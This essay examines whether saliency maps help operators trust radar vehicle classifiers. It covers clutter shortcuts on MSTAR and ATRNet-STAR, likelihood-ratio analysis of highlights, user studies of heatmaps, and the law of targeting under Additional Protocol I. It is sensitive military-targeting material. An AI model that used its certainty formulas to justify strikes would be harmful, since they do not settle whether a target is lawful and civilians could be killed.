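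In four of the eight networks, the clutter contributed more than the vehicle. The most accurate network relied on clutter most, but AM-CNN relied on it least and was third in accuracy. A developer could not have told from the test results which of the two relied more on clutter. Relying on the grass does not lower accuracy when the test images show the same grass.

Li and colleagues also found a positive interaction between clutter and vehicle in all eight networks, meaning that together they raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing the clutter from a complete image can therefore lower the score by more than the clutter's share suggests.

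One of the cues is brightness. The signal-to-clutter ratio compares the average pixel value of the vehicle, $\bar m_{\text{veh}}$, with that of the clutter, $\bar m_{\text{clu}}$:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\bar m_{\text{veh}}}{\bar m_{\text{clu}}}.$$

A vehicle four times as bright as its surroundings has a ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR, the ratio differs between vehicle types but is similar in the training and test images of each type, so it helps to identify the type. For the four types with the lowest ratios, the vehicle had a negative Shapley value in A-ConvNet, meaning that adding the vehicle lowered the score for the correct label on average.

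To test this explanation, Li and colleagues made the clutter in each training image brighter or darker so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels. The clutter's share dropped, which confirms that the networks had used its brightness. The share remained substantial in the larger networks, which could still use the texture of the grass because rescaling doesn't change the pattern of bright and dark points.

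### A data set with five scenes

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It contains airborne radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, taken from four angles in five scenes. The vehicles are not always in the centre of the image. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so the number of distinct images is about 97,000.

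Shaya tested whether the wider range of scenes had removed the shortcut, using ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on photographs. For each kind of input, Shaya trained three copies of the network and tested them on images masked in the same way:

- *Full image*: nothing is masked.
- *Background only*: a black square covers the vehicle.
- *Vehicle square*: only the square around the vehicle is visible.
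- *Mask only*: the network sees where the black square lies, but no radar data.

The mask-only test is needed because the square follows the vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, so its position might identify the vehicle's type. The square is the same size in every image of a data set, so it cannot reveal the vehicle's size.

| Test | Full image | Background only | Vehicle square | Mask only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
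| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square in the background-only test measured 96 by 96 pixels, or 28.8 metres on each side. The remaining grass was about nine metres or more from the vehicle, yet it was enough to identify the vehicle type in 73.3% of cases. A small network trained from scratch reached 39.9% accuracy from a border only 2.4 metres wide. The cue is therefore not limited to track marks or disturbed ground next to the vehicle.

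Classifying from the background also gave 63.3% accuracy on ATRNet-STAR, 25 times the rate for guessing. This may be partly because the standard split assigns images to training and testing at random. Images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so many test backgrounds probably have a close copy in the training set.

The results for the vehicle square are harder to interpret. Shaya concludes that the vehicle alone is enough for a high score. But on MSTAR the visible square is 19.2 metres wide, and the largest vehicle would fill less than a tenth of it. The rest is shadow and nearby grass. Heiligers and Huizing's result for images cut to the vehicle's outline supports that conclusion better.

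In the last row, Shaya trained the network on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested it in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy was 96.8% on other images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. Covering the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, with a gain in each of the three, so the network trained on full images had used the background, and the new backgrounds led it to wrong labels. The background-only result fell from 75.6% in the training scenes to 6.9% in the new ones, close to the mask-only result.

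But covering the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The remaining loss may come from ground inside the square or from changes in the vehicle's own echoes, which depend partly on the surface around it. So a network that never used the ground might still fail in a new place.

### Pretraining on radar images

Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks). Its developers trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. One might expect this training to teach the model more about vehicles and make it depend less on the ground.

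On full images, SARATR-X matched ConvNeXt, with 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. From the background alone, it reached 79.2% and 67.5%, 5.9 and 4.2 points more than ConvNeXt. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in radar images teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, but did not test this.

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The background-only networks show that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else, but it may not use more when the vehicle is visible. The scene change is more direct evidence, and there the difference is small. Covering the background raised the accuracy of SARATR-X by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and that of ConvNeXt by 8.0 points. In any case, pretraining on radar images did not remove the reliance on the background.

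### Shortcuts on the vehicle itself

Shaya also examined the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down. This angle changes the vehicle's shadow and pattern of echoes. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy on ATRNet-STAR averaged about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding training angles did not help unless they were closer to the test angle.

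In another experiment, the network was trained on images of 30 types at both 15 and 60 degrees, but on images of the other ten only at 15 degrees. When tested at 60 degrees, it recognised the ten types in 9.0% of cases, compared with 22.4% when it had been trained on no type at that angle. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing among all 40. Shaya's interpretation is that the network had learned to treat the appearance of a 60-degree image as a sign of those 30 types.

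Much of that appearance is on the vehicle, so a faithful map could highlight the hull even if the network was responding to the angle and not to what distinguishes one vehicle from another. The position of the highlight can show whether the network relied on the vehicle or the ground, but it would not reveal this shortcut. The radar operator knows the angle, however, and Shaya recommends comparing it with the angles in the training data for each candidate type and referring the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

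### Why a highlight on the hull misses the ground

Saliency maps gave some warning about MSTAR. Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to their network and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. A developer who looked only at maps for the other four would have had no reason to suspect that the network relied on clutter. In their paper on HDANet, a network designed to ignore clutter, Li and colleagues say that maps show dependence on clutter only qualitatively, because they score single pixels in single images and give no total for a region.

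The difference matters because the clutter covers so much of the image. Suppose that 2 of every 100 pixels belong to the vehicle and have an attribution of 10 each, while 95 belong to the clutter and have an attribution of 0.2 each. The vehicle's total is 20 and the clutter's is 19, so they contribute almost equally. On the screen, however, the clutter appears at 2% of the colour scale. A threshold at 15% of the maximum, as in the original Grad-CAM paper, would hide it, and the operator would see a bright vehicle on blank ground. Multiplying the map by the brightness of the image, as MS-CAM does, would strengthen this impression.

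An operator may therefore see a highlight on the hull even when the classifier gets half its score from the grass. This matters when a unit moves to new terrain, where the ground may cause a wrong label while the highlight stays on the vehicle.

Before deployment, a developer can measure how much the classifier depends on clutter by testing it on ground absent from its training images and by swapping the clutter around the vehicles. Li and colleagues needed eight runs for their three regions, which would also be quick enough to show an operator how much the clutter contributed to the detection on the screen, if the system could outline the vehicle and its shadow.

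### Networks designed to rely on the vehicle

The simplest remedy is to remove the clutter before classification, commonly with a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which keeps pixels that are much brighter than their surroundings. The HDANet paper tested this on A-ConvNet. The detector lowered accuracy on the standard test from 98.1% to 94.9%, partly because it also removes the shadow, but raised accuracy from 69.1% to 85.3% when the researchers trained on one grassland and tested on two others. A developer who looked only at the standard test would therefore have rejected the more robust version.

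*IRASNet* (2024) also reports that performance drops markedly when a network trains and runs on the vehicle and shadow alone. It therefore reduces the influence of clutter inside the network instead of cutting the clutter out of the image, and its tests include clutter that the network has not seen. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) uses 100 large clutter images from another part of the MSTAR release to check how far its method reduces the effect of the background.

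HDANet learns a mask that keeps the features at the vehicle's position and suppresses the others. It also trains on copies of each image with small rotations and added noise, and learns to produce similar features for all of them. Measured with Shapley values for two regions, clutter contributed 15.4% of HDANet's score, compared with 26.0% to 55.7% for five other networks. On the test with new grassland, HDANet reached 94.8%, and none of the other methods exceeded 85.3%.

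This is better evidence than a saliency map that highlights the vehicle, because both checks examine the network's behaviour. But the scene test used only three vehicle types, all on grass. The researchers also took the mask's examples of where the vehicle is from another network's saliency maps, made with a variant of Grad-CAM. If those maps had highlighted clutter, HDANet could have learned to keep it.

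The HDANet paper also disputes the claim by Fein-Ashley and colleagues that attention modules make radar classifiers more explainable. In some MSTAR images, an attention module gave the clutter more weight than the vehicle. ECCNet, which combines such a module with an image reconstruction task, got 46.7% of its score from clutter, even though its input was cropped to 64 by 64 pixels. Attention layers learn from the same training data as the rest of the network, so they can strengthen a shortcut if it helps predict the label.

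Jang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, try to separate vehicles from clutter without training on outlines. Their system, SlotSAR, divides the features from SARATR-X between two "slots", one for the vehicle and one for the background, and learns by reconstructing the features from both. On ATRNet-STAR, the average overlap between the vehicle slot's area and the vehicle's true outline was 35.1%, compared with 30.3% for the best earlier method. SlotSAR's average overlap on new scenes was 28.5%.

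Like the localisation scores for saliency maps, this overlap measures where the system places the vehicle, not what a classifier would use. Jang and colleagues do not report whether the vehicle slot improves recognition. Even a perfectly placed slot might not remove the background's influence, because a network's layers mix information from neighbouring parts of the image. A feature at the turret's position can already contain information about the grass beside it.

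Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, instead rewrite a network's features as physical components, such as the echo from a corner or a cylinder, and derive the label from a weighted sum of them. An analyst could see that a corner echo counted towards "T-72", but the ground can also produce strong echoes, so the analyst would still need to swap the clutter to find out whether the corner was on the tank.

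## What a highlight adds to the case that a detection is right

In the third step, the operator infers that the label is right because the classifier used the vehicle. This inference can fail even when the map is faithful, for example when the classifier mistakes a civilian truck for a missile launcher. The highlight may still make the label more probable, but how much more depends on how often maps highlight the vehicle when the label is wrong.

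### The likelihood ratio of a highlight

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the label is right and the observation is that the map lies on the vehicle:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{on vehicle}\mid \text{label right})}{P(\text{on vehicle}\mid \text{label wrong})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the label is correct after seeing the map equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by this ratio. Odds are the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong, so a probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33.

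The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 70% of a detector's alerts have the right label. The saliency map highlights the vehicle in 95% of right alerts and 90% of wrong ones, because most errors confuse one vehicle with another. A map that highlights the vehicle then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90 = 1.06, which raises the odds that the label is right to 2.46 and the probability from 70% to about 71%. A map that highlights something else has a ratio of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, which lowers the probability to about 54%.

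These figures can be worked out from 1,000 hypothetical alerts. Assume that the highlight lies on the object in the box for 95% of real vehicles, whatever their label, but for only 20% of false alarms, such as rocks.

| | All alerts | Highlight on the object | Highlight elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Another type of vehicle | 280 | 266 | 14 |
| No vehicle | 20 | 4 | 16 |
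| Total | 1,000 | 935 | 65 |

A highlight on the object lowers the probability of a false alarm from 2% to 0.4%, but slightly raises the probability that the object is a different vehicle, from 28% to 28.4%. It therefore gives no reassurance to an operator worried that the detector has labelled a truck "missile launcher".

The result depends on the kinds of error the detector makes. If 260 of the 300 wrong alerts were rocks and shadows and 40 were other vehicles, a map that behaved the same way would highlight the object in 30% of wrong alerts. A highlight on the object would then raise the probability that the detection is right from 70% to about 88%, and one elsewhere would lower it to about 14%. But an operator can often recognise a rock or shadow without a map, at least in a clear photograph.

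In the original example, a map is more useful as a warning than as a confirmation. The likelihood ratio of an on-vehicle map can't exceed 1 divided by its frequency among wrong alerts, which is 90% here, so the limit is 1.11. Even if every correct alert had a map on the vehicle, the highlight would raise the probability that the alert is right from 70% to only 72%. An off-vehicle map has no such limit, because if correct alerts never produced one, a single off-vehicle map would prove the label wrong.

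Only 65 of the 1,000 alerts have a map off the object, though, and 35 of those have the right label. An operator who dismissed all 65 would lose 35 correct detections to avoid 30 errors, and would still face 270 wrong labels with maps on the object. A map off the object therefore justifies a second look at the image, but not dismissing the alert. The warning may be even weaker for radar classifiers that draw on clutter, since many of their correct labels could come with highlights on the ground.

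### Evidence the operator already has

A map's likelihood ratio should count only information the operator doesn't already have. The detector's box already marks the object, so if the software confines every map to the box, the map's position has a likelihood ratio of 1. The 70% in the example should be the share of correct labels among alerts with the same score. If maps look tidier when the score is high, an operator who raises confidence once for the score and again for the tidy map counts the same evidence twice.

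For one common design of network, the link between map and score is exact. These networks average each feature map in the last layer and compute the score as a weighted sum of the averages. Chapagai and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM, before it discards negative values, then gives a map $M_c$ proportional to the weighted sum of the feature maps, and that

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c),$$

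where the grid has $H$ by $W$ cells, $z_c$ is the score before it becomes a probability and $b_c$ is a fixed offset. On a 10-by-10 grid, a score of 3 above the offset always produces values that add up to 300, wherever they lie. Someone who has seen the score can learn something new only from the location.

The researchers tested whether a highlight's location helps show that a finding is right. They trained their two chest X-ray networks on images from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' findings were wrong. For each finding, the researchers divided the share of the map inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so that a uniform map scores 1. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for right and wrong findings alike, and fewer than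 3% scored below 1, so the map was usually concentrated on the chest even when the finding was wrong.

To see whether a concentrated map marks a right finding, one can pick a right and a wrong finding at random and ask how often the right one scores higher. For the convolutional network, the results were:

| Hospital | Map concentration | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48% | 65% |
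| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

Chance is 50%. The published error rates can also be used to estimate real likelihood ratios roughly. In Hanoi, 43.4% of all reported findings were right, compared with 49.7% of the half with the most concentrated maps, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. At the training hospital, the share fell from 36.4% to 35.2%, a ratio of about 0.95, so a concentrated map counted slightly against the finding. Selecting the more confident half of the Hanoi findings gives a ratio of about 1.8. If a detection had a 70% chance of being right beforehand, these ratios would change that to 75%, 69% and 81%, respectively.

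Chapagai and colleagues then fitted an error detector at the training hospital, first using the network's confidence alone and then adding the maps. The maps improved detection by at most about one percentage point at any site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi they made it worse, because the relationship learned at the training hospital was reversed there. The researchers attribute much of the reversal to a different mix of findings and errors, the same factor that raised the illustrative result from 71% to 88%. The chest fills much of an X-ray, so their criterion is lenient, and a finer measure of location might do better. Vehicles in wide frames are smaller targets, but the logic of the test would be the same.

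### Maps for a wrong label

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. If a map would highlight the dog whatever label it explained, that highlight is equally probable whether the label is right or wrong, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Rudin criticises publishing maps only for the correct label, because readers then never see that a wrong label would have produced the same map.

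One photograph does not show how often this happens, and maps for different labels can differ, as with the sheep and the cow of Petsiuk and colleagues. Still, the two labels an operator most needs to tell apart belong to similar objects, which share most of their parts. Suppose that a classifier's scores for a civilian truck divide among its parts as follows:

| Part | "Missile launcher" | "Truck" | Difference |
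|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Load | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total score | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The classifier ranks "missile launcher" first and "truck" second, and would give "missile launcher" a probability of 55% if these were the only two labels. The map is faithful and lies on the truck. It shows the load at half strength and the cab and wheels in full colour, although the cab and wheels do nothing to distinguish a launcher from a truck. An operator who asks for the map for "truck" will see almost the same picture, and may wrongly take it as support for either label.

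A more useful map would explain the difference between the two scores. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values make this easy, because subtracting one score's map from the other's gives the map of the difference. In the example, this map marks only the load, so an operator knows which part to examine. But rescaling would turn the 0.2 into full red, so the display should also give the two scores. The map also doesn't show what the classifier found there, and a stack of pipes can occupy the same place on a truck as a launch tube.

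*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) sorts maps by the question they answer, including whether they explain one label or a coarser group of labels. It warns that users with a different question in mind may misread them. For example, a highlight on the cab may well be evidence for "large wheeled vehicle" that an operator reads as evidence for "launcher".

A strong map for a label that the classifier did not choose can carry some information. Chapagai and colleagues found that when the convolutional network missed a finding, its map for that finding was more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent. They describe these cases as near misses, where the evidence fell just short of the threshold. The score indicated near misses more reliably than the map did, so an operator could identify one from the unchosen label's score alone.

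### People judging predictions with maps

People might notice more in a map than whether it covers the object. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 participants recruited online, 50 for each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a picture, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the label names so that nobody could rely on their own knowledge of, say, birds. The results therefore measure what people got from the explanation alone.

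The table converts their results for heatmaps into likelihood ratios. BagNet is a classifier designed to be interpretable, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The last two columns give the probability that a prediction is right after a participant has accepted or rejected it, starting from a probability of 70%.

| Heatmap and images | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio of acceptance | After acceptance | After rejection |
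|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 | 72% | 66% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 | 75% | 60% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 | 75% | 57% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 | 71% | 69% |

For Grad-CAM on birds, where the labels are similar species, acceptance raised the probability that the label was right by hardly more than the highlight did in the illustrative example. In every row, rejection lowered the probability by more than acceptance raised it, but never made the label more likely wrong than right. Participants differed widely, and with 50 people per study, the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

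In a second task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own map, and chose the right one. With Grad-CAM maps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time for birds and 51.2% for everyday objects when the classifier's first choice was right. When it was wrong, they chose correctly 26.4% and 30.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This matters for an operator who compares the map for "missile launcher" with the map for "truck", because the comparison helped least when the classifier was wrong.

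*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, because opinions on such qualities differ greatly. The criticism concerns explanations that compare an image with stored examples. It applies less to the task of choosing among four maps, because that task has a right answer.

Participants also said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and by 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving. So they would have given up the most accuracy where errors do the most harm, for explanations that barely helped them spot errors.

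HIVE hid the labels, but an operator sees the label and can judge it against the picture. The experiment in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* is closer to that situation. Its 320 lay participants saw an image with the classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw a visual aid. One aid was a salient-object map, which a separate program makes by marking whatever stands out in the picture, without using the classifier. Another was Extremal Perturbation, which looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's score high.

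| Aid in addition to label and confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images with that label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the pictures, half of those because the researchers had altered them slightly to fool it. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dog pictures. On altered pictures of dogs, the aids tended to make people agree with the wrong label. The researchers observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong, and that on a dog they mark a broad region of the body rather than the feature that identifies the breed.

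Heatmaps did better on ordinary photographs of everyday objects. After the researchers weighted the results by how often easy and hard pictures occur in practice, the classifier alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw its label and confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But the salient-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, also helped. So some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object, which a detector's box already does.

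Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% some null result, with many reporting more than one. When people had to judge the classifier, for example by predicting its errors, maps helped mostly when the classifier was wrong. When people had to judge the image, maps helped only when the classifier was right.

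The first pattern fits the asymmetry between warning and confirmation. To decide whether a label is right, an operator has to look at the vehicle as well as judge the software. Müller also reports that when a map marks informative areas, people tend to infer that the label is correct, which is the third step of the operator's reasoning. This tendency can make people agree with the software more often without making them more accurate, and in one study maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images. Maps that looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions did not help people deal with the wrong ones.

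Newer experiments have not shown a clear gain from heatmaps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used visual puzzles in which people infer a missing panel from a pattern. In the first study, 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either an occlusion heatmap or a written explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed after they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. These figures combine both kinds of explanation, so they do not isolate the effect of the heatmap.

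In the second study, 100 participants worked in five groups of 20. The groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the probability of every possible answer scored highest, but neither heatmaps nor any other addition significantly beat showing the AI's answer alone. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far apart, and had otherwise kept the participant's answer. A detector could use the gap between its probabilities for "missile launcher" and "truck" in the same way.

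Listing the second label is not enough by itself. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's top two answers, without saliency maps, clearly helped them on questions the AI had answered correctly but did not meaningfully help on the others.

Some studies measure only trust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated their agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification". Such ratings can show which maps people find convincing. To learn whether the trust is warranted, a researcher must also compare the ratings for correct and incorrect labels.

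### Measuring the rates for a military detector

Al-Omari and colleagues did not measure how often Digital Shield's maps highlight the vehicle when the label is right and when it is wrong. In the closest test in Müller's review, experts classified sonar images of mines no more accurately with saliency maps than without them. The 95% and 90% in the example are therefore placeholders for numbers that a developer would have to measure on the system.

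Measuring what a highlight adds requires alerts from the intended sensor and terrain, with each object's true identity established independently of the software. The sample should include civilian vehicles and decoys. Before looking at the results, the developer would fix a rule for "on the vehicle", such as at least half of the displayed saliency falling inside the vehicle's outline, then apply it to the maps exactly as operators would see them. Counting the results separately for correct labels, misidentified vehicles and false alarms would give real numbers for the table of 1,000 alerts. Repeating the count within bands of the detector's score would show what the map adds to the score.

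Wrong labels are scarce in test data. The standard MSTAR test has 2,425 images, and a classifier that is 99% accurate mislabels about 24 of them, too few to estimate how often wrong labels come with off-vehicle maps. The test also contains no false alarms, because every image shows a vehicle. Even with 1,000 alerts and 300 errors, as in the example, the 95% interval for the likelihood ratio of an off-vehicle map would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The probability that the label is right after such a map could therefore be from 42% to 65%.

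A second measurement would compare three groups of operators. One would judge the alerts with the label, box and score, another would also see the map, and a control group would see a highlight painted over the box instead of the map. The developer would record how often each group accepted right and wrong labels. If the real map helps no more than the painted highlight, its benefit does not come from the classifier. The share of wrong labels in the test should match the share expected in use, since heatmaps made little difference to lay participants when two thirds of the labels were wrong but helped them when the share was realistic. Given the reversal between hospitals, the developer would also have to repeat both measurements whenever the system moves to new terrain or meets a different mix of vehicles.

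## From a recognised vehicle to a positive identification

The operator's last step is to get from a correct label to permission to attack, and a vehicle-type classifier provides little of the information this step requires. Armed forces call the knowledge they want at this point positive identification, and the law of armed conflict adds duties that only partly overlap with it.

### Positive identification

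The US military adopted the term "positive identification" for ground combat when its operations in Afghanistan and Iraq began. Its rules-of-engagement cards, which tell soldiers when they may use force, define it as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, take the definition from the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook*, which reprints the cards.

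The definition does not mention the type of object. A soldier may be reasonably certain that a tank firing at the platoon is a legitimate target without knowing whether it is a T-72 or a T-62. Recognising a vehicle as a pickup truck, however, does not establish whether anyone may attack it. The type is only evidence, and its strength depends on the war. If only one side has T-72s, recognising one is nearly enough to determine whose tank it is, but in Ukraine both armies use them, so the type is weak evidence of which side a tank belongs to.

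Schmitt and Schauss, a law professor and a US Army lawyer, warn against treating positive identification as a legal standard. The word "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty, but the level the law requires depends on the circumstances. Commanders also use the term in rules of engagement to demand more certainty than the law does, for policy reasons. In 2013, for example, the White House required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. An attack can therefore be lawful and still break the rules of engagement.

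### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects, that they have no special protection (as ambulances do), that they are military objectives, and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is probably customary law too, which binds states that have not joined the treaty. The United States has not joined, but according to Schmitt and Schauss it generally accepts the Protocol's targeting provisions as customary.

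An object is a military objective under Article 52(2) if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature. A car or a lorry contributes only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for a military purpose. A burnt-out tank would probably fail the condition about advantage, but a classifier trained on intact tanks might still label it "T-72", and a faithful saliency map would highlight the hull.

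Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and singling out the particular person or object. A saliency map could help only with assessing reliability, and only for one source, the classifier. Sari also argues that the duty applies to the actual object being attacked, not to a category such as "enemy tanks". Verifying that T-72s in general are military objectives therefore does not fulfil the duty for the particular T-72 on the screen.

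Two further rules deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The US Defense Department long denied that these presumptions were customary law. Its 2016 *Law of War Manual* ruled out only attacks based on hypothetical or speculative considerations, a position Schmitt and Schauss criticise. The July 2023 revision instead requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

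The duty to verify applies to every attack, but the presumptions apply only if someone doubts. The two are linked in a 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which drafted the Protocol's first version. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) quotes the commentary's requirement that decision-makers call for additional information "even if there is only slight doubt" and seriously check the accuracy of what they receive. A convincing highlight could interfere with this by removing an operator's doubt without giving good evidence. The operator would then stop asking for more reconnaissance, and the presumption of civilian status would not apply.

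### How certain an attacker must be

The Protocol does not state how much doubt rules out an attack. The delegates who negotiated it left the question open, and Schmitt and Schauss point out that armies have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. They review several attempts at an answer:

| Position | How certain the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| UK military manual | Only "substantial doubt" protects a person, and this does not override the commander's duty to keep troops safe |
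| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | Certain enough that a reasonable attacker would not hold back |
| Geoffrey Corn | Reasonable suspicion for military equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and more for civilians who join the fighting |
| Adil Haque | The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and must be stronger still for less valuable targets |

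Corn borrows his levels from American law on police searches, where a deeper intrusion needs better evidence. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a classifier, because the label decides which level applies. If the software labels a civilian truck "missile launcher" and the operator believes it, the operator will require only reasonable suspicion instead of the higher standard for civilian objects.

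Schmitt and Schauss propose a sliding scale in place of fixed levels. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept:

$$V_{DE}\,P_{DE} > V_{UH}\,P_{UH}.$$

Here $V_{DE}$ is the value of the desired effect, $P_{DE}$ the probability of achieving it, $V_{UH}$ the weight of the unintended harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target, and $P_{UH}$ the probability of that harm. The probabilities break down further:

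$$P_{DE} = P_{TI}\,P_{KD}\,N_{KD}, \qquad P_{UH} = P_{TM}\,P_{KD}.$$

$P_{TI}$ is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and $P_{TM}$ is the probability that the attacker has mistaken a protected person or object for a military objective. $P_{KD}$ is the probability that the weapon kills or destroys what it hits, and $N_{KD}$ expresses how closely the destruction is tied to the desired effect. For instance, killing a commander may achieve little if a deputy takes over within the hour.

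If $P_{KD}$ is the same on both sides, it cancels. Since $P_{TM} = 1 - P_{TI}$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{P_{TI}}{1-P_{TI}} > \frac{V_{UH}}{V_{DE}\,N_{KD}}.$$

The left side is the odds that the identification is correct. If the harm of a mistake weighs three times as much as the expected gain, the odds must exceed 3, which is a probability of 75%. If it weighs nineteen times as much, the probability must exceed 95%. If it weighs only half as much, a probability of 34% is enough, and the attacker is allowed to strike something that is probably civilian.

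Haque's position rules out that last case, which is also hard to reconcile with the wording of the presumptions on doubt. Schmitt and Schauss do require a minimum level of certainty, since nobody may attack on speculation, but evidence that makes a target 34% likely to be military is more than speculation. They insist that the formulas are only a way of thinking and that no commander should calculate with them. Even so, the formulas make clear that the legal question is how likely the target is to be a military objective, and the probability that the vehicle type is correct is only one contribution to that.

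### Three claims about one vehicle

An operator who moves from "T-72" to "attack" has to establish three separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What a faithful map adds |
|---|---|---|
| This is a T-72 | The image, other sensors, known equipment in the area | Whether the label came from the vehicle or its surroundings |
| It belongs to the enemy or serves a military purpose now | Unit positions, intercepted signals, surveillance over time, informants | Nothing directly |
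| Attacking it now is lawful | The crew's conduct, protected status, civilians nearby, the advantage expected | Nothing directly |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "T-72" label has a 70% chance of being right, and that 80% of real T-72s in the area are in enemy hands and in use. Leaving aside mislabelled vehicles that happen to be lawful targets anyway, the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%. In the earlier example, a highlight on the vehicle raised the chance of a right label to about 71%, which would raise the probability of a lawful target to about 57%. The highlight would change a decision only if the required certainty lay between 56% and 57%. Even if the operator knew for certain that the vehicle was a T-72, the probability of a lawful target would be 80%.

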